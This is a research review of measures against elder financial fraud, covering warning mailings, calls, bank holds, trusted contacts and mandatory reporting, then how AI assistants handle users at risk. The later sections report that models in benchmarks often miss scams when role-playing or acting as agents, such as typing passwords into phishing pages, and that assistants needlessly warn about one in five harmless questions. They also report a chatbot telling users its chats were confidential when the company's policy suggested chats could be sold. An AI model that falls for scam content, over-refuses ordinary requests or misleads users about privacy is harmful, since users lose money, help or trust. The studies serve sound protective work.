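The campaign seems to have helped the most frequent payers least. Among long-standing victims, 17.7% of those who received no warning sent exactly one more intercepted payment, compared with 11.7% of those who received repeated mailings. The shares who sent three or more were nearly the same, at 9.1% and 8.7%. Since chronic victims provided most of the revenue in the seized records, the money lost may have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of people paying.

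Repeated mailings kept about one household in 20 from paying again during the four months. Each household received five mailings, so it took roughly 100 mailings to stop one household from paying. At an assumed cost of $1 a mailing, the campaign would need to prevent four payments of about $29 for each household it stopped to save more than it cost. It might well do so if the effect lasts, especially since inspectors intercept only some of the payments people send.

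In a later survey of recipients, 116 of the 136 people who answered the question (85%) wanted another alert if they responded to a similar fraud. Only about a third of respondents remembered the letter, so those who answered may have been unusually receptive. Embarrassment made up about a tenth of the feelings people reported, less than relief or worry about future fraud, but about 70% had not talked to anyone about what had happened, which leaves relatives little chance to help.

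### Warning calls and fraud-awareness training

Volunteers who warn people about fraud by telephone can answer questions and notice when someone sounds unconvinced. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes two trials of this approach. In one, a 2003 study by the AARP Foundation, volunteers reached 119 people whose names the FBI had found on fraudsters' call sheets. Some heard a warning about telemarketing fraud, and others answered questions about television. Within five days, a second caller gave them a mock fraudulent sales pitch, and the people who had heard the warning were significantly less susceptible to it.

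In 2014, Scheibe and colleagues used a similar method with 895 past victims identified by the Postal Inspection Service. They warned some people about the type of fraud used in the mock pitch and others about a different type, then waited two or four weeks before making the pitch. Both warnings helped. People warned about the same type were more likely to refuse outright, but only that warning lost some of its effect over time. General advice may therefore be more useful when nobody knows what the next fraudster will try. According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, the researchers chose these participants without asking for their consent, so people had no reason to expect a test. The trial could not show whether the warnings reduced the money people later lost to real fraudsters.

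The effects of training usually wear off. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by a committee of officials, researchers and company staff, covers several studies that retested people later. The table combines its findings with those of Jensen and colleagues.

| What people received | When researchers tested them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet about tech-support fraud | Two weeks later | No better than people without the leaflet |
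| Security awareness training | Within a month | Benefit gone |
| In-person tutorial that covered phishing | Six months later | No better at spotting phishing than before |
| Short video or text about investment fraud | Six months later | No better than people without it |
| The same video or text, with a reminder after three months | Six months later | Still less interested in fraudulent offers |

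The people in the leaflet study also received an identity card holder with another warning inside. More than half still went along with a fake support worker, who needed them to enter a number from the back of that card.

Warnings fail partly because people think the warnings are meant for someone else. In a survey of 2,000 adults cited in the FTC review, 83% thought they were less likely to be scammed than other people. Ueno and colleagues cite Japanese research on "It's Me" fraud, in which a caller typically poses as a relative in trouble. The research found that 95.2% of victims had believed they would not be scammed.

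A fraudster can also prepare the victim to dismiss a warning. People who bought gift cards for scammers told researchers that they had seen the warning signs in the shops, but the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs. Frightening people doesn't help much either. In a 2003 study, researchers told people to imagine a man in a black ski mask at the door, asking for money, whenever they answered the phone. This did not stop them from engaging with a fraudulent caller later, but people who had made their own plan for ending such a call did better.

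Changing how people read a fraudulent letter may not be enough to protect them. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* describes an experiment in which researchers prompted some people to concentrate on a letter's exact details and others on its overall meaning. Both groups were about equally willing to reply. Everyone received a prompt, so both prompts may have helped a little, or neither may have helped.

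In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a mass warning through its online banking portal, mainly to customers over 40. It asked them to hang up on anyone who called to ask for their login code, even if the caller claimed to be from the police or a bank. Jensen and colleagues compared fraud among older and younger customers in the six months before and after the warning, and found no significant effect. The share of fraud victims among customers over 40 in their data rose sharply after the warning.

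The study included only 247 fraud victims, so it could have missed a modest reduction. But 149 of them had lost money to telephone fraud, the subject of the message. Some customers may never have opened the message. One of the bank's fraud experts found it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from a bank. A fraudster can repeat the same advice to sound genuine.

According to the review *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, researchers have largely ignored whether training has lasting benefits for older people. Education may not be the best place to start. DeLiema and Sur (2022), in *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility*, used repeated measurements of older adults to estimate the effects of improving their psychological well-being or their health and financial literacy. Better well-being reduced susceptibility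 to scams more than better literacy did. However, the study simulated these improvements and did not test a real intervention, and raising well-being by even 10% could be much harder than distributing leaflets.

**Call blocking.** The FTC review suggests call blocking as one way to reduce people's exposure to fraud, but cites no trial of it. Blocking is attractive for people with memory problems because they don't have to remember anything for it to work. It fails when the fraudster uses a number the service doesn't recognise, or writes on social media instead. A strict blocker may also block calls from a hospital or a new carer, which matters more for an isolated person than for most. A trial would need to count these missed calls as well as the frauds prevented.

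### Bank staff, temporary holds and trusted contacts

Jane Isay, a former book editor, was 81 when a pop-up message on her computer led her to call a stranger. He said thieves were about to take $35,000 from her bank account. He told her to withdraw the money so someone could collect it for safekeeping, and to keep her phone on so he could direct her. The first branch didn't have enough cash. By the time she reached the second, someone had alerted the head teller, who asked whether the phone was still on and then wrote her a note: "You're being scammed, don't say anything. We've called the police." According to Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors* (2026), the teller later told her that Isay was the third person caught up in the scam that day, and one of the others had lost her life savings.

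The teller succeeded partly because she wrote the message down. If she had spoken, the man on the phone could have explained it away, especially since he had already warned Isay that thieves had taken over the bank. If Isay had transferred the money from home, nobody would have seen that a stranger was directing her. Staff questioning is a plausible safeguard, but the evidence for it is mainly stories like this one.

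A temporary hold on a suspicious payment gives staff more time to investigate. Before these holds became common, US brokers and other financial professionals already had to report suspicious payments to the Treasury, but these reports seldom led to the money being recovered. Privacy laws also made it hard to consult a customer's relatives. In 2016 the association of state securities regulators adopted a model law allowing brokers and investment advisers to delay a suspicious payment from an older person's account and discuss their concerns with a trusted contact. By the end of 2020, 30 states had similar provisions. The delays can last for 15 to 25 days, with a possible ten more, and the firm has to investigate during the delay.

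Since 2018, rules from FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, have allowed brokers nationwide to place such holds. They also require brokers to make reasonable efforts to get a trusted contact's name from each customer. None of these rules requires a firm to hold a payment. Rininger (2023) points out that banks and credit unions would still have no duty to stop a scam if FINRA's rules applied to them, but argues that permission alone can matter because some institutions will act only when the law clearly allows it. Several states have passed laws of this kind for banks.

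*Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) estimates that the model law reduced reports of elder financial exploitation by about 14% of the average, with the effect growing from 9% in the first year to 23% in the second. The researchers counted the reports that financial institutions sent to the Treasury from each county between 2014 and 2020. Reports were rising nationally, so they compared the change in states that had adopted the law with the change in states that had not yet done so.

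An earlier version of the study, Carlin, Umar and Yi (2020), *Deputization*, estimated the reduction at only 4% to 6%. The estimate is imprecise, since it roughly tripled in the later version. That version had more data from after the laws took effect, which could explain some of the difference.

The fall in reports may not mean that exploitation fell, because staff could simply have been resolving more cases themselves. A broker who calls a customer's daughter and learns that the payment is genuine has no reason to file a report. To check whether exploitation had fallen, Carlin and colleagues looked at crimes that local police had recorded and passed to the FBI. Financial crimes against people over 65 also fell after the law, and crimes involving more money fell further. This makes a real reduction more likely, since a broker's decision not to file a report with the Treasury doesn't directly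 affect police records.

It is less clear whom the laws deterred. In a sample of 1,051 reports of elder financial exploitation examined by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, strangers were suspects in 51% and relatives in 36%. A son who is stealing his mother's savings may learn that her adviser can now freeze a payment and ask questions. Bole (2025) notes that advisers told family members about the laws, which added to the deterrent effect. A romance scammer in Myanmar is unlikely to know or care about a US state's laws. If most of the benefit came from deterring relatives, the 14% reduction would overstate the protection against strangers.

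A hold may still stop a stranger who needs the money quickly. The man directing Isay relied on her having no time to think, so even a day's delay might have defeated him. But someone who has spent two months gaining a victim's trust can wait another three weeks, and may use the delay to convince her that the bank is part of the problem. The victim can also move her money to another bank.

Naming a relative as a trusted contact can be risky. In the same sample of reports, the average loss was $50,200 when the victim knew the suspect, compared with $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. A customer may name the son who is taking her money, because she trusts him or because he filled in the form. The US rules let staff avoid a contact they suspect. According to AARP's *Law Aims to Protect Against Financial Abuse*, North Carolina encourages institutions to let customers list several trusted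 people and allows institutions to withhold information about an inquiry even from family. Naming two people who don't depend on each other would also help, though an isolated person may struggle to think of even one.

But isolated people may benefit most. Carlin and colleagues found larger reductions in places where older people had fewer social ties, perhaps because an adviser was the only person in a position to notice. They also found no increase in regulatory action against advisers, so there was no sign that advisers used the new powers to exploit customers. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that calling a trusted contact resolved nine out of ten cases and that holds were a last resort. That figure is one official's impression, but it suggests that a call is often enough.

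### Customers who insist on paying

A hold interferes with a decision that belongs to the customer. Adults are entitled to make unwise choices, such as lending money to an unreliable brother or spending a pension on lottery tickets. A person lacks capacity for a decision only if he cannot understand the relevant facts, or cannot remember and weigh them long enough to choose. A man with dementia may be able to decide where he wants to live but not whether an investment is sound. Because capacity is specific to a decision and a time, a diagnosis or a person's age cannot establish whether he has it.

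Many fraud victims have mental capacity but are acting on false information. The Michigan woman who sent money to someone posing as Johnny Depp may have been able to weigh the facts as she understood them. She wanted to help Depp, but he got none of the money. A short hold on the payment, to give someone time to tell her this, does not go against her wishes in the way that stopping a gift to her real brother would.

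This justification weakens as the hold goes on. Suppose her bank shows her that the photographs are copied and the accounts belong to strangers, and she still wants to pay. She may have weighed the evidence and decided to take the risk, in which case the bank would be overruling a capable adult. Or the impersonator may have told her to expect this conversation. The woman who blocked an FBI agent's number had heard the truth from people in a position to know it. Staff can't easily tell these situations apart, and they have only a few weeks to try.

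Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets police order banks to restrict the account of someone they reasonably believe is about to pay a scammer. The restriction can last up to 30 days at a time, even if the person objects. This protects victims who deny the fraud and would wait for an ordinary hold to end and then pay. It also makes errors more serious, because an officer who is wrong about the fraud takes away a competent person's control of their own money.

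Shame makes these conversations harder. Survey respondents describe likely scam victims as gullible and unintelligent, and a customer who accepts the bank's explanation has to see herself that way. "I felt so stupid," Isay said, although the fraud had failed. Langton and DeLiema advise social workers to be firm about the risk while avoiding blame, and explain how persuasive fraudsters' methods are. This could make it easier for a victim to change her mind without feeling foolish.

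Treating old age as a sign of incapacity makes the problem worse. Most participants in the experiment by Yu and colleagues did not go along with the invented government agency, though their average age was over 85. If a bank questioned every customer over 80 about large payments, some would resent it and move their accounts, and others might learn to invent a harmless reason. A bank has better reason to ask when a customer who is taking instructions by phone makes an unusual payment to a new recipient.

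### Reporting to adult protective services

Adult protective services are the US public agencies that investigate the abuse, neglect and exploitation of vulnerable adults. Most states require certain people to report suspected abuse to these agencies, and some of those states include bank staff. The agency decides whether each report meets its criteria, and about 62% did in 2020. An investigator then looks into each case that qualifies and may offer help or refer it to the police.

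Kohn, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mandated Reporting of Elder Abuse*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that mandatory reporting makes older people safer. It is also unclear whether it increases reporting. Of five studies, two linked it to more reports and three found no significant effect. One of the two positive studies followed Washington State for only six months after its law took effect, so it may have measured a brief surge. The most relevant study covered financial exploitation in all 50 states and found no significant increase in reports.

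A rise in reports of exploitation would not prove much, because the number can go up or down when protection improves. Staff will find more exploitation if they look harder, but they will have less to report if they prevent it. The association behind the model law on holds said in 2019 that many of the first states to adopt it had seen a "drastic increase" in reports from firms, but Kohn and colleagues point out that the association published no data to support this. Carlin and colleagues, by contrast, treat a fall in reports to the Treasury as a success.

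The main weakness of a duty to report is that a victim who has capacity can usually refuse an agency's help after a report is made, and one who believes she is engaged to a film star probably will. The duty may also keep people from confiding in anyone. A woman who knows that her doctor has to report what she says about her son may not mention him. In nearly every state, the duty covers past abuse even if there is no further danger, for example because the abuser has died, and the victim then has to go through an investigation that cannot protect her.

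In about half of the states, these laws can cover someone solely because of age or the difficulties of advanced age. A bank clerk could therefore have to report suspected exploitation of a healthy 70-year-old who doesn't want it reported, but not of a healthy 50-year-old in the same position.

Wisconsin leaves more to professional judgement. Professionals who would otherwise have to report may decide not to if a report would be against the older adult's best interests, but they must write down why. Under state guidance, they should consider what the person wants and whether a report would damage trust or might increase the risk. Nobody reviews the decision at the time, but a professional may be sued if the decision was unreasonable and harm follows. The exception could let some exploitation continue, especially where a frightened victim asks for silence. But it avoids investigations that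 a capable person has good reason not to want, and the evidence for compulsory reporting is too weak to justify ignoring those reasons.

### How the measures compare

The table ranks the measures by how strong the evidence is that they reduce fraud or exploitation, starting with the strongest.

| Measure | Best evidence | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated mailings to known victims | Randomised trial that tracked real payments | Five points fewer paid again | Only four months, and only postal fraud |
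| Warning calls to known victims | Two randomised trials with mock sales pitches | Less susceptible for up to a month | Real losses not measured |
| Holds and trusted contacts | Comparison of states before and after new laws | About 14% fewer reports, and fewer recorded crimes | May have deterred relatives more than strangers |
| Brief training with a reminder | Randomised trial with invented investments | Less interest in fraudulent offers for six months | Choices involved no real money |
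| A single warning letter | Same trial as the repeated mailings | 2.4 points fewer paid again | Could be chance |
| Staff questioning | Individual cases | Some payments stopped | No comparison with similar customers |
| Call blocking | None | Unknown | Fraudsters can change number or channel |
| Mandatory reporting | Five studies of reporting rates | Mixed | No evidence of greater safety |
| One message to all customers | Before-and-after study at one bank | No significant effect | Could have missed a small benefit |

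Holds would rank higher if measures were judged by how much money they might save. A hold stops the money even if the customer remembers no advice, whereas a mailed warning has to persuade someone who may not remember reading it. The typical payment a mailed warning prevents is about $29, while the average loss in older people's complaints to the FBI is $38,500. Preventing one loss of that size would save as much as preventing about 1,300 payments to a mail fraudster.

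## What an AI assistant should do when its user is at risk

A bank usually learns of a payment only when the customer tries to make it. By then a fraudster may have spent weeks gaining the customer's trust, and the customer may have mentioned him to an AI assistant several times. Suppose a woman whose husband died last year asks an assistant how to move $80,000 of savings to an investment site that a man she met online two months ago recommended. She has not asked whether the site is genuine, and nothing in her question proves that it is fraudulent.

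The right response depends partly on whether the assistant can make payments for the user. An assistant that only gives advice can influence the user's decision but has no way to block a payment. An AI agent with access to the user's bank account would make the transfer itself, so a mistake could lose the user's money before they had read any warning.

### Possible responses, from a warning to a refusal

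The assistant could answer her question and add a warning that describes how romance baiting works, since her situation fits it closely. A general reminder to be careful would probably do little, because people tend to assume such warnings are meant for someone else. She can read the description in a few seconds and still make her own decision.

The assistant could also ask whether she has met the man in person, whether he chose the site, and whether he has asked her to keep the investment secret. If he is a former colleague she sees every month, the assistant has less reason to worry. If he has told her to tell the bank that the money is for house repairs, that is strong evidence of fraud. The assistant should then refuse to help her write that explanation, because the lie would get around the bank's own checks.

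An assistant that only gives advice can suggest a delay, for example by asking the user to wait a day and look up the investment site in the financial regulator's register. An agent that acts on the user's behalf can impose the delay itself. Suppose a day's delay costs someone making a legitimate investment $20 in inconvenience, and prevents only one in ten of the frauds it delays. With $80,000 at stake, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above one in 400.

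Referral works best when it is specific. The assistant should tell the user to call her bank's fraud team on the number printed on her card, since a number from the investment site would lead back to the fraudster. If she has already paid, the assistant should warn her about recovery scams before she searches the web for help.

Hearing from someone she knows could be more persuasive. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over and found that they often detected scams with the help of people they trusted. But an assistant that messaged her son without permission would reveal a romance she may have kept private, and she might never confide in it again. She should choose the trusted contact herself, in advance. A new contact should take a few days to become active, because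 otherwise the man could persuade her to make him the contact.

If an AI agent suspects that its user is being defrauded, refusing to make a payment is more useful than refusing to explain how a bank transfer works. The fraudster would readily explain the transfer, but the agent's refusal to pay removes the quickest way to send the money. The user can still make the transfer themselves, so the refusal interferes with them less than a bank's temporary hold does, and the agent needs less evidence to decline a payment than a bank needs to block one. The agent should tell the user that it has not paid and why. Blaming a technical fault would deceive the user, who would probably just try again.

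### Whether assistants notice a fraud

An assistant can respond in these ways only if it notices that something may be wrong. Squire, in *AI can answer almost anything. But can it spot a scam?*, tested ChatGPT and Gemini on 35 scenarios, each in four versions with progressively clearer signs of fraud. In one scenario, a user asks how to use a Bitcoin ATM. Later versions add that the user wants to pay a tax bill, then that paying late carries a penalty, and finally that the demand came by text message. Each assistant answered every version three times, for a total of 840 answers. Claude scored them from 0, for help without any caution, to 4, for an answer that began with a scam warning and explained how to stay safe.

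When the question contained all the signs of fraud, the assistants flagged it about 95% of the time. They also warned about roughly one in five harmless questions. Suppose 10,000 people ask about moving money and 100 of them are dealing with a fraudster. At those rates, the assistants would correctly warn 95 people and needlessly warn 1,980, so about one warning in 22 would be correct. That error rate is acceptable when the warning is a sentence of advice, but an agent that refused a payment on every warning would be unusable. The true false-positive rate may be lower, because even the harmless questions were about subjects that scammers favour, such as Bitcoin ATMs.

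Some answers also failed seriously despite the 95% average. One user wanted a quicker way to scratch the coating off 20 gift cards so they could read the codes to a man over the phone. Every answer from both assistants offered practical tips, and none mentioned fraud. On a question about a job forwarding parcels, a common way to recruit people to move criminals' money or goods, ChatGPT scored 0 once and 4 twice. A real user would ask once and might get the bad answer. Squire works for F-Secure, a company that sells protection against scams, but has published the code and every scored answer.

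The widow also phrases her request to move her savings as a routine task. If she doesn't mention the man, the assistant sees only an ordinary question about bank transfers.

### Advising compared with acting

Models that recognise a fraud when someone asks for advice may still go along with it when they are role-playing. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 2,141 fraudulent messages, emails and posts. In the adviser setting, the model commented on the message as a helpful assistant. In the role-play setting, it imagined being a particular person, described using details from real fraud cases, and said what it would do. If the model asked for more information, it received up to three further messages that added false credentials, then urgency, then an emotional appeal. The table gives the percentage of frauds that four of the models identified.

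| Model | Online relationship, as adviser | Online relationship, in role-play | Fake job, as adviser | Fake job, in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 92% | 98% | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99% | 85% | 84% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 72% | 77% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 72% | 86% | 1% |

All 15 models did worse in the role-play on both kinds of fraud, and most did worse in Chinese than in English. These models are old. The role-play is also an imperfect stand-in for an agent, because a model told to imagine being a hopeful job seeker may portray what such a person would do. The test included no honest messages, so a model that treated every message as fraud would have scored 100%. It also counted a model as failing if it was still asking for details after four rounds, although asking the widow questions may be better than giving her an instant verdict.

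A similar problem arises with phishing. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (1P_Blake, 2026) reports that a current model can almost always tell whether an email is dangerous when asked. But an agent with access to the inbox and the saved passwords may still open the link and type the real password into a fake login page. 1Password sells a password manager, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

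Since models perform better as advisers, one option is to have a separate model review large payments to new recipients before the agent makes them. The reviewer would see the widow's description of the man and the site's web address. It would not be responsible for completing her transfer, so it might be less likely to treat signs of fraud as obstacles to get around.

### What victims leave out

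In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*, Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 10,994 fraud reports and mark which of 11 manipulation tactics each one described. Two people also labelled 228 of these reports. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model agreed with the people at 0.69 on average, and the two people agreed with each other at 0.68. A small model could therefore identify the tactics in a written account about as consistently as a trained person.

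The accounts were often incomplete. The model found deliberate rapport-building, such as flattery or romantic interest, in only 4.9% of romance-scam reports, although romance scams work by building rapport. Wen and colleagues suggest that victims may find such details too personal, or may not describe them as something the fraudster did. The researchers also told the model to count only explicit evidence. When it found a fake document, website or other false credential, only 11.4% of its notes included a specific detail such as a web address.

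Some of the clearest signs of fraud also appear only after the victim has paid. Among reports of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 58.5% described escalating demands, such as a fee to withdraw money, and 54.3% described the fraudster disappearing. Before the widow sends anything, the assistant would have to rely on other signs, such as fabricated credentials or platforms (in 85.1% of those reports), promises of unrealistic returns (42.7%) and a move to a private messaging app (22.6%).

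Wen and colleagues recommend follow-up questions to draw out what victims don't think to mention, such as whether other people seemed to be profiting from the same investment. An assistant could ask the widow this too. She may be harder to help than the people in the reports, most of whom had already realised they had been deceived. She still trusts the man and may describe him as her partner.

### Whether users listen

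Even a correct warning may not change a user's mind. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) compared three groups of people in simulated scam calls. One group got no warning, one got a single warning when the caller brought up their finances, and one got a language model's predictions of the caller's next words at each stage. The predictions raised suspicion more than the single warning did. But the researchers had told everyone that the call might be a scam, and they measured suspicion, not money lost.

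A prediction may work well for the widow because it doesn't require her to trust the assistant more than she trusts the man. The assistant could tell her that if the site is fake, someone will probably ask her to pay a tax or fee before she can withdraw her profits. If that happens, she will have seen the evidence herself, perhaps in time to refuse to pay.

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) reports a user study in which AI help made people better at spotting scams, especially fake job offers. The people who were worst at spotting scams also found the help least useful. Participants over 44 tended to rate the help lower for romance scams, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other traits. An assistant that learned from users' ratings might therefore give fewer warnings to the people who need them most.

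*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a prototype that assigns a message to one of seven stages of a romance scam, then uses GPT-4o to explain the classification and offer three suggestions. The explanation is probably the more useful part, since a user could compare it with what the suspected scammer has said to them. Nobody appears to have tested whether any assistant of this kind reduces real victims' losses.

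### What developers offer

Developers have mostly promoted scam checks that users must ask for. At a company event, OpenAI said people used ChatGPT to detect scams three times as often as scammers tried to misuse it. That ratio shows demand, but not how often ChatGPT was right or whether it saved anyone money, and it can only count the misuse OpenAI noticed. The company has a training partnership with Older Adults Technology Services, part of AARP, the US organisation for older people.

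OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* gives readers a prompt for checking suspicious messages and says that ChatGPT does not replace their own judgement. The prompt is useful to someone who already has doubts, but the widow has none, so she would have no reason to use it.

Measures that don't rely on the user suspecting something have mainly concerned children and suicide risk. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the companion-chatbot company Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. In 2026 it announced measures to direct users who express thoughts of self-harm towards support. In January 2026, OpenAI began using account details and patterns of use to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. In August 2025 it had proposed letting users name a contact whom ChatGPT could reach in a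 severe emotional crisis. A similar feature for suspected fraud would need a different trigger, because a woman about to send her savings to a man she loves may seem happy.

The companies' published principles leave room for both protection and choice. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. Human agency and care are two of its five main values, and it treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values. "Ordinarily" allows for exceptions such as the widow's case. She instructs the assistant to transfer the money, but she wants a real investment, and perhaps a real relationship.

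In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to consider users' long-term wellbeing and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic generally favours autonomy. That is a good reason to help someone invest if they understand the risk, but a much weaker one for helping the widow invest before anyone has told her that the investment may not exist. If she has seen the evidence and still wants to go ahead, an assistant that only advises has done most of what it reasonably can, though an agent could still decline to make the payment for her.

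### Advice that is safe for some users but not others

Even when no fraud is involved, the same advice can be safe for one person and harmful to another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions about health and personal finance. They chose four themes in each area, including debt and home ownership, and wrote six questions per theme based on Reddit posts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user.

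People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, isolation and chronic illness. The researchers kept three profiles for each level and theme. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The ratings were based on how likely and severe any harm would be, and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards.

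| Client's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Finance advice, with the profile | Health advice, with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | About 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. Both ratings were of the same answers, so the two-point drop for highly vulnerable clients came entirely from the information the judge had about those clients. A developer that tested only for a generic user would have considered all the advice safe.

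A second experiment tested whether it helps for users to say more about themselves. The researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. The facts came from 14 in the profile, such as income and debts. In one version, the researchers first added the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. In the other, they first added the facts that regular users of AI models said they would be most likely to mention, based on rankings from 100 people per theme.

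This raised the rating for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without the profile. The choice of facts made no significant difference, because users were willing to share most of what the professionals thought mattered. Of the five facts that users were most likely to mention, an average of 4.5 were also in the professionals' top five for health, and 3.75 for finance.

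Two explanations seem plausible. Even when given five facts, the models lacked nine others that the judge could see, and the danger to a highly vulnerable client may come from all these facts in combination. The widow might mention her husband's death and the $80,000, but not that this is all she has and that nobody else looks at her accounts. Or the models may have had enough information but given much the same advice anyway. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also tested only single replies, so it could not show whether an assistant would do better by asking questions and using the answers.

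The exact scores deserve little weight because the researchers did not check the judge against human experts. A model that reads about a poor, isolated and ill client might mark down almost any answer. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the pattern held for all three models in both areas, but one judge rated them all, so any bias in it could have produced the pattern. The profiles were also invented, and people may not disclose in a real conversation what they say they would. Still, it is hard to see how a judge could assess the danger of an $80,000 investment without knowing whether the investor has any other money.

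### What happened to Character.AI's records

An assistant that knows more about a widowed user can protect her better, but its developer may then hold a record of her bereavement, her savings and how readily she trusts strangers. A fraudster would pay for that record and could get it through a hacker, a dishonest employee or a sale of the company. Users have little control over who will own the company in five years.

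Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its customers typically spent two hours a day on the platform. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, describes a court filing by the Department of Justice's bankruptcy office. According to the office, a chatbot told users who asked about privacy that it was a "safe, confidential space", but the company's privacy policy was ambiguous and suggested that the company could sell at least some users' chats.

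In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale of Character.AI users' private chats, which covered more than 21 million US accounts. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the chats came with profiles, internet addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with chatbots posing as therapists. Under the terms at that time, the buyer could have resold the data and would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data on request.

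The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was one day old when Character.AI chose it to open the auction. Character.AI later disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it, according to Constantin (2026), *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further user consent. The court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to North Carolina's attorney general, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

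Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will keep the platform running and that user data will transfer, so people will keep their accounts and chat histories. Data from under-18s' accounts will not transfer. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

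Nothing suggests that the buyer intends to exploit anyone, and the court could still limit how the buyer uses the data. Many users may also prefer to keep their chats. But the risk scores show that a company can end up selling records it made for its own use. If an assistant's developer had scored its users by how easily a fraudster could deceive them, a sale on similar terms would have given the buyer a better list of potential victims than any Epsilon sold.

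### Protecting people without keeping a list

A developer could let the assistant infer vulnerability only within the current conversation. If the widow mentions her husband's death and her online friend, the assistant can use both facts in its answer but does not keep them for later conversations. This prevents a profile from building up and gives a system trained on users' approval less chance to learn who is susceptible. But investment fraud can develop over months. If she first mentioned the man in October and asks about the transfer in a new conversation in December, the assistant will not connect the two.

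Promising not to store a label such as "likely fraud victim" protects a user much less than it seems to if her chats are kept. Someone who bought the chats could run a model over them and recreate the label, just as AutoProfiler inferred dozens of attributes from people's Reddit posts. Deleting old chats protects her far better than deleting the label, though she may want to keep them.

An opt-in scheme would let a user decide for herself how much the assistant remembers. While she is well and under no pressure, she might name her sister as a trusted contact and ask the assistant to delay any payment above $5,000. This would especially help someone who expects her memory to get worse. However, people who sign up are probably warier of fraud than those who don't. A fraudster could also persuade her to switch the scheme off, so switching it off should take a few days and trigger a notice to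 her sister.

If a protection applies to everyone, the agent doesn't have to infer who is vulnerable. For example, it could check the regulator's register and wait a day before anyone's first large payment to an investment site. Suppose 10,000 people request such a payment and fraudsters are deceiving 200 of them. A system that delays only the 1,000 people it considers vulnerable might reach 60 of the 200 and delay 940 legitimate payments. Delaying everyone would reach all 200 but would also delay 9,800 legitimate payments.

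In this example, selecting vulnerable people causes 16 unnecessary delays for each fraud reached, compared with 49 under the universal rule. But it also misses 140 victims and requires a judgement about every user. The universal rule seems better for a single day's wait. For something more intrusive, such as calling a relative, that rule's 9,800 mistakes would be far too many, and the widow's advance consent is a better basis for the call than a score.

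## What the law requires of developers, platforms and banks

Suppose a woman sees a Facebook advertisement for a fake investment and sends the fraudster £20,000. An AI tool may have written the advertisement, Facebook's software selected it for her, her bank sent the money and another bank received it. If she lives in Britain and paid by domestic bank transfer, the two banks will probably have to refund her. In the United States she would usually have no right to a refund, because she approved the payment herself. Neither country gives her a simple claim against Facebook or the AI developer.

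### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a law against using AI to target vulnerable people. It bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities must assess each case on its facts, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

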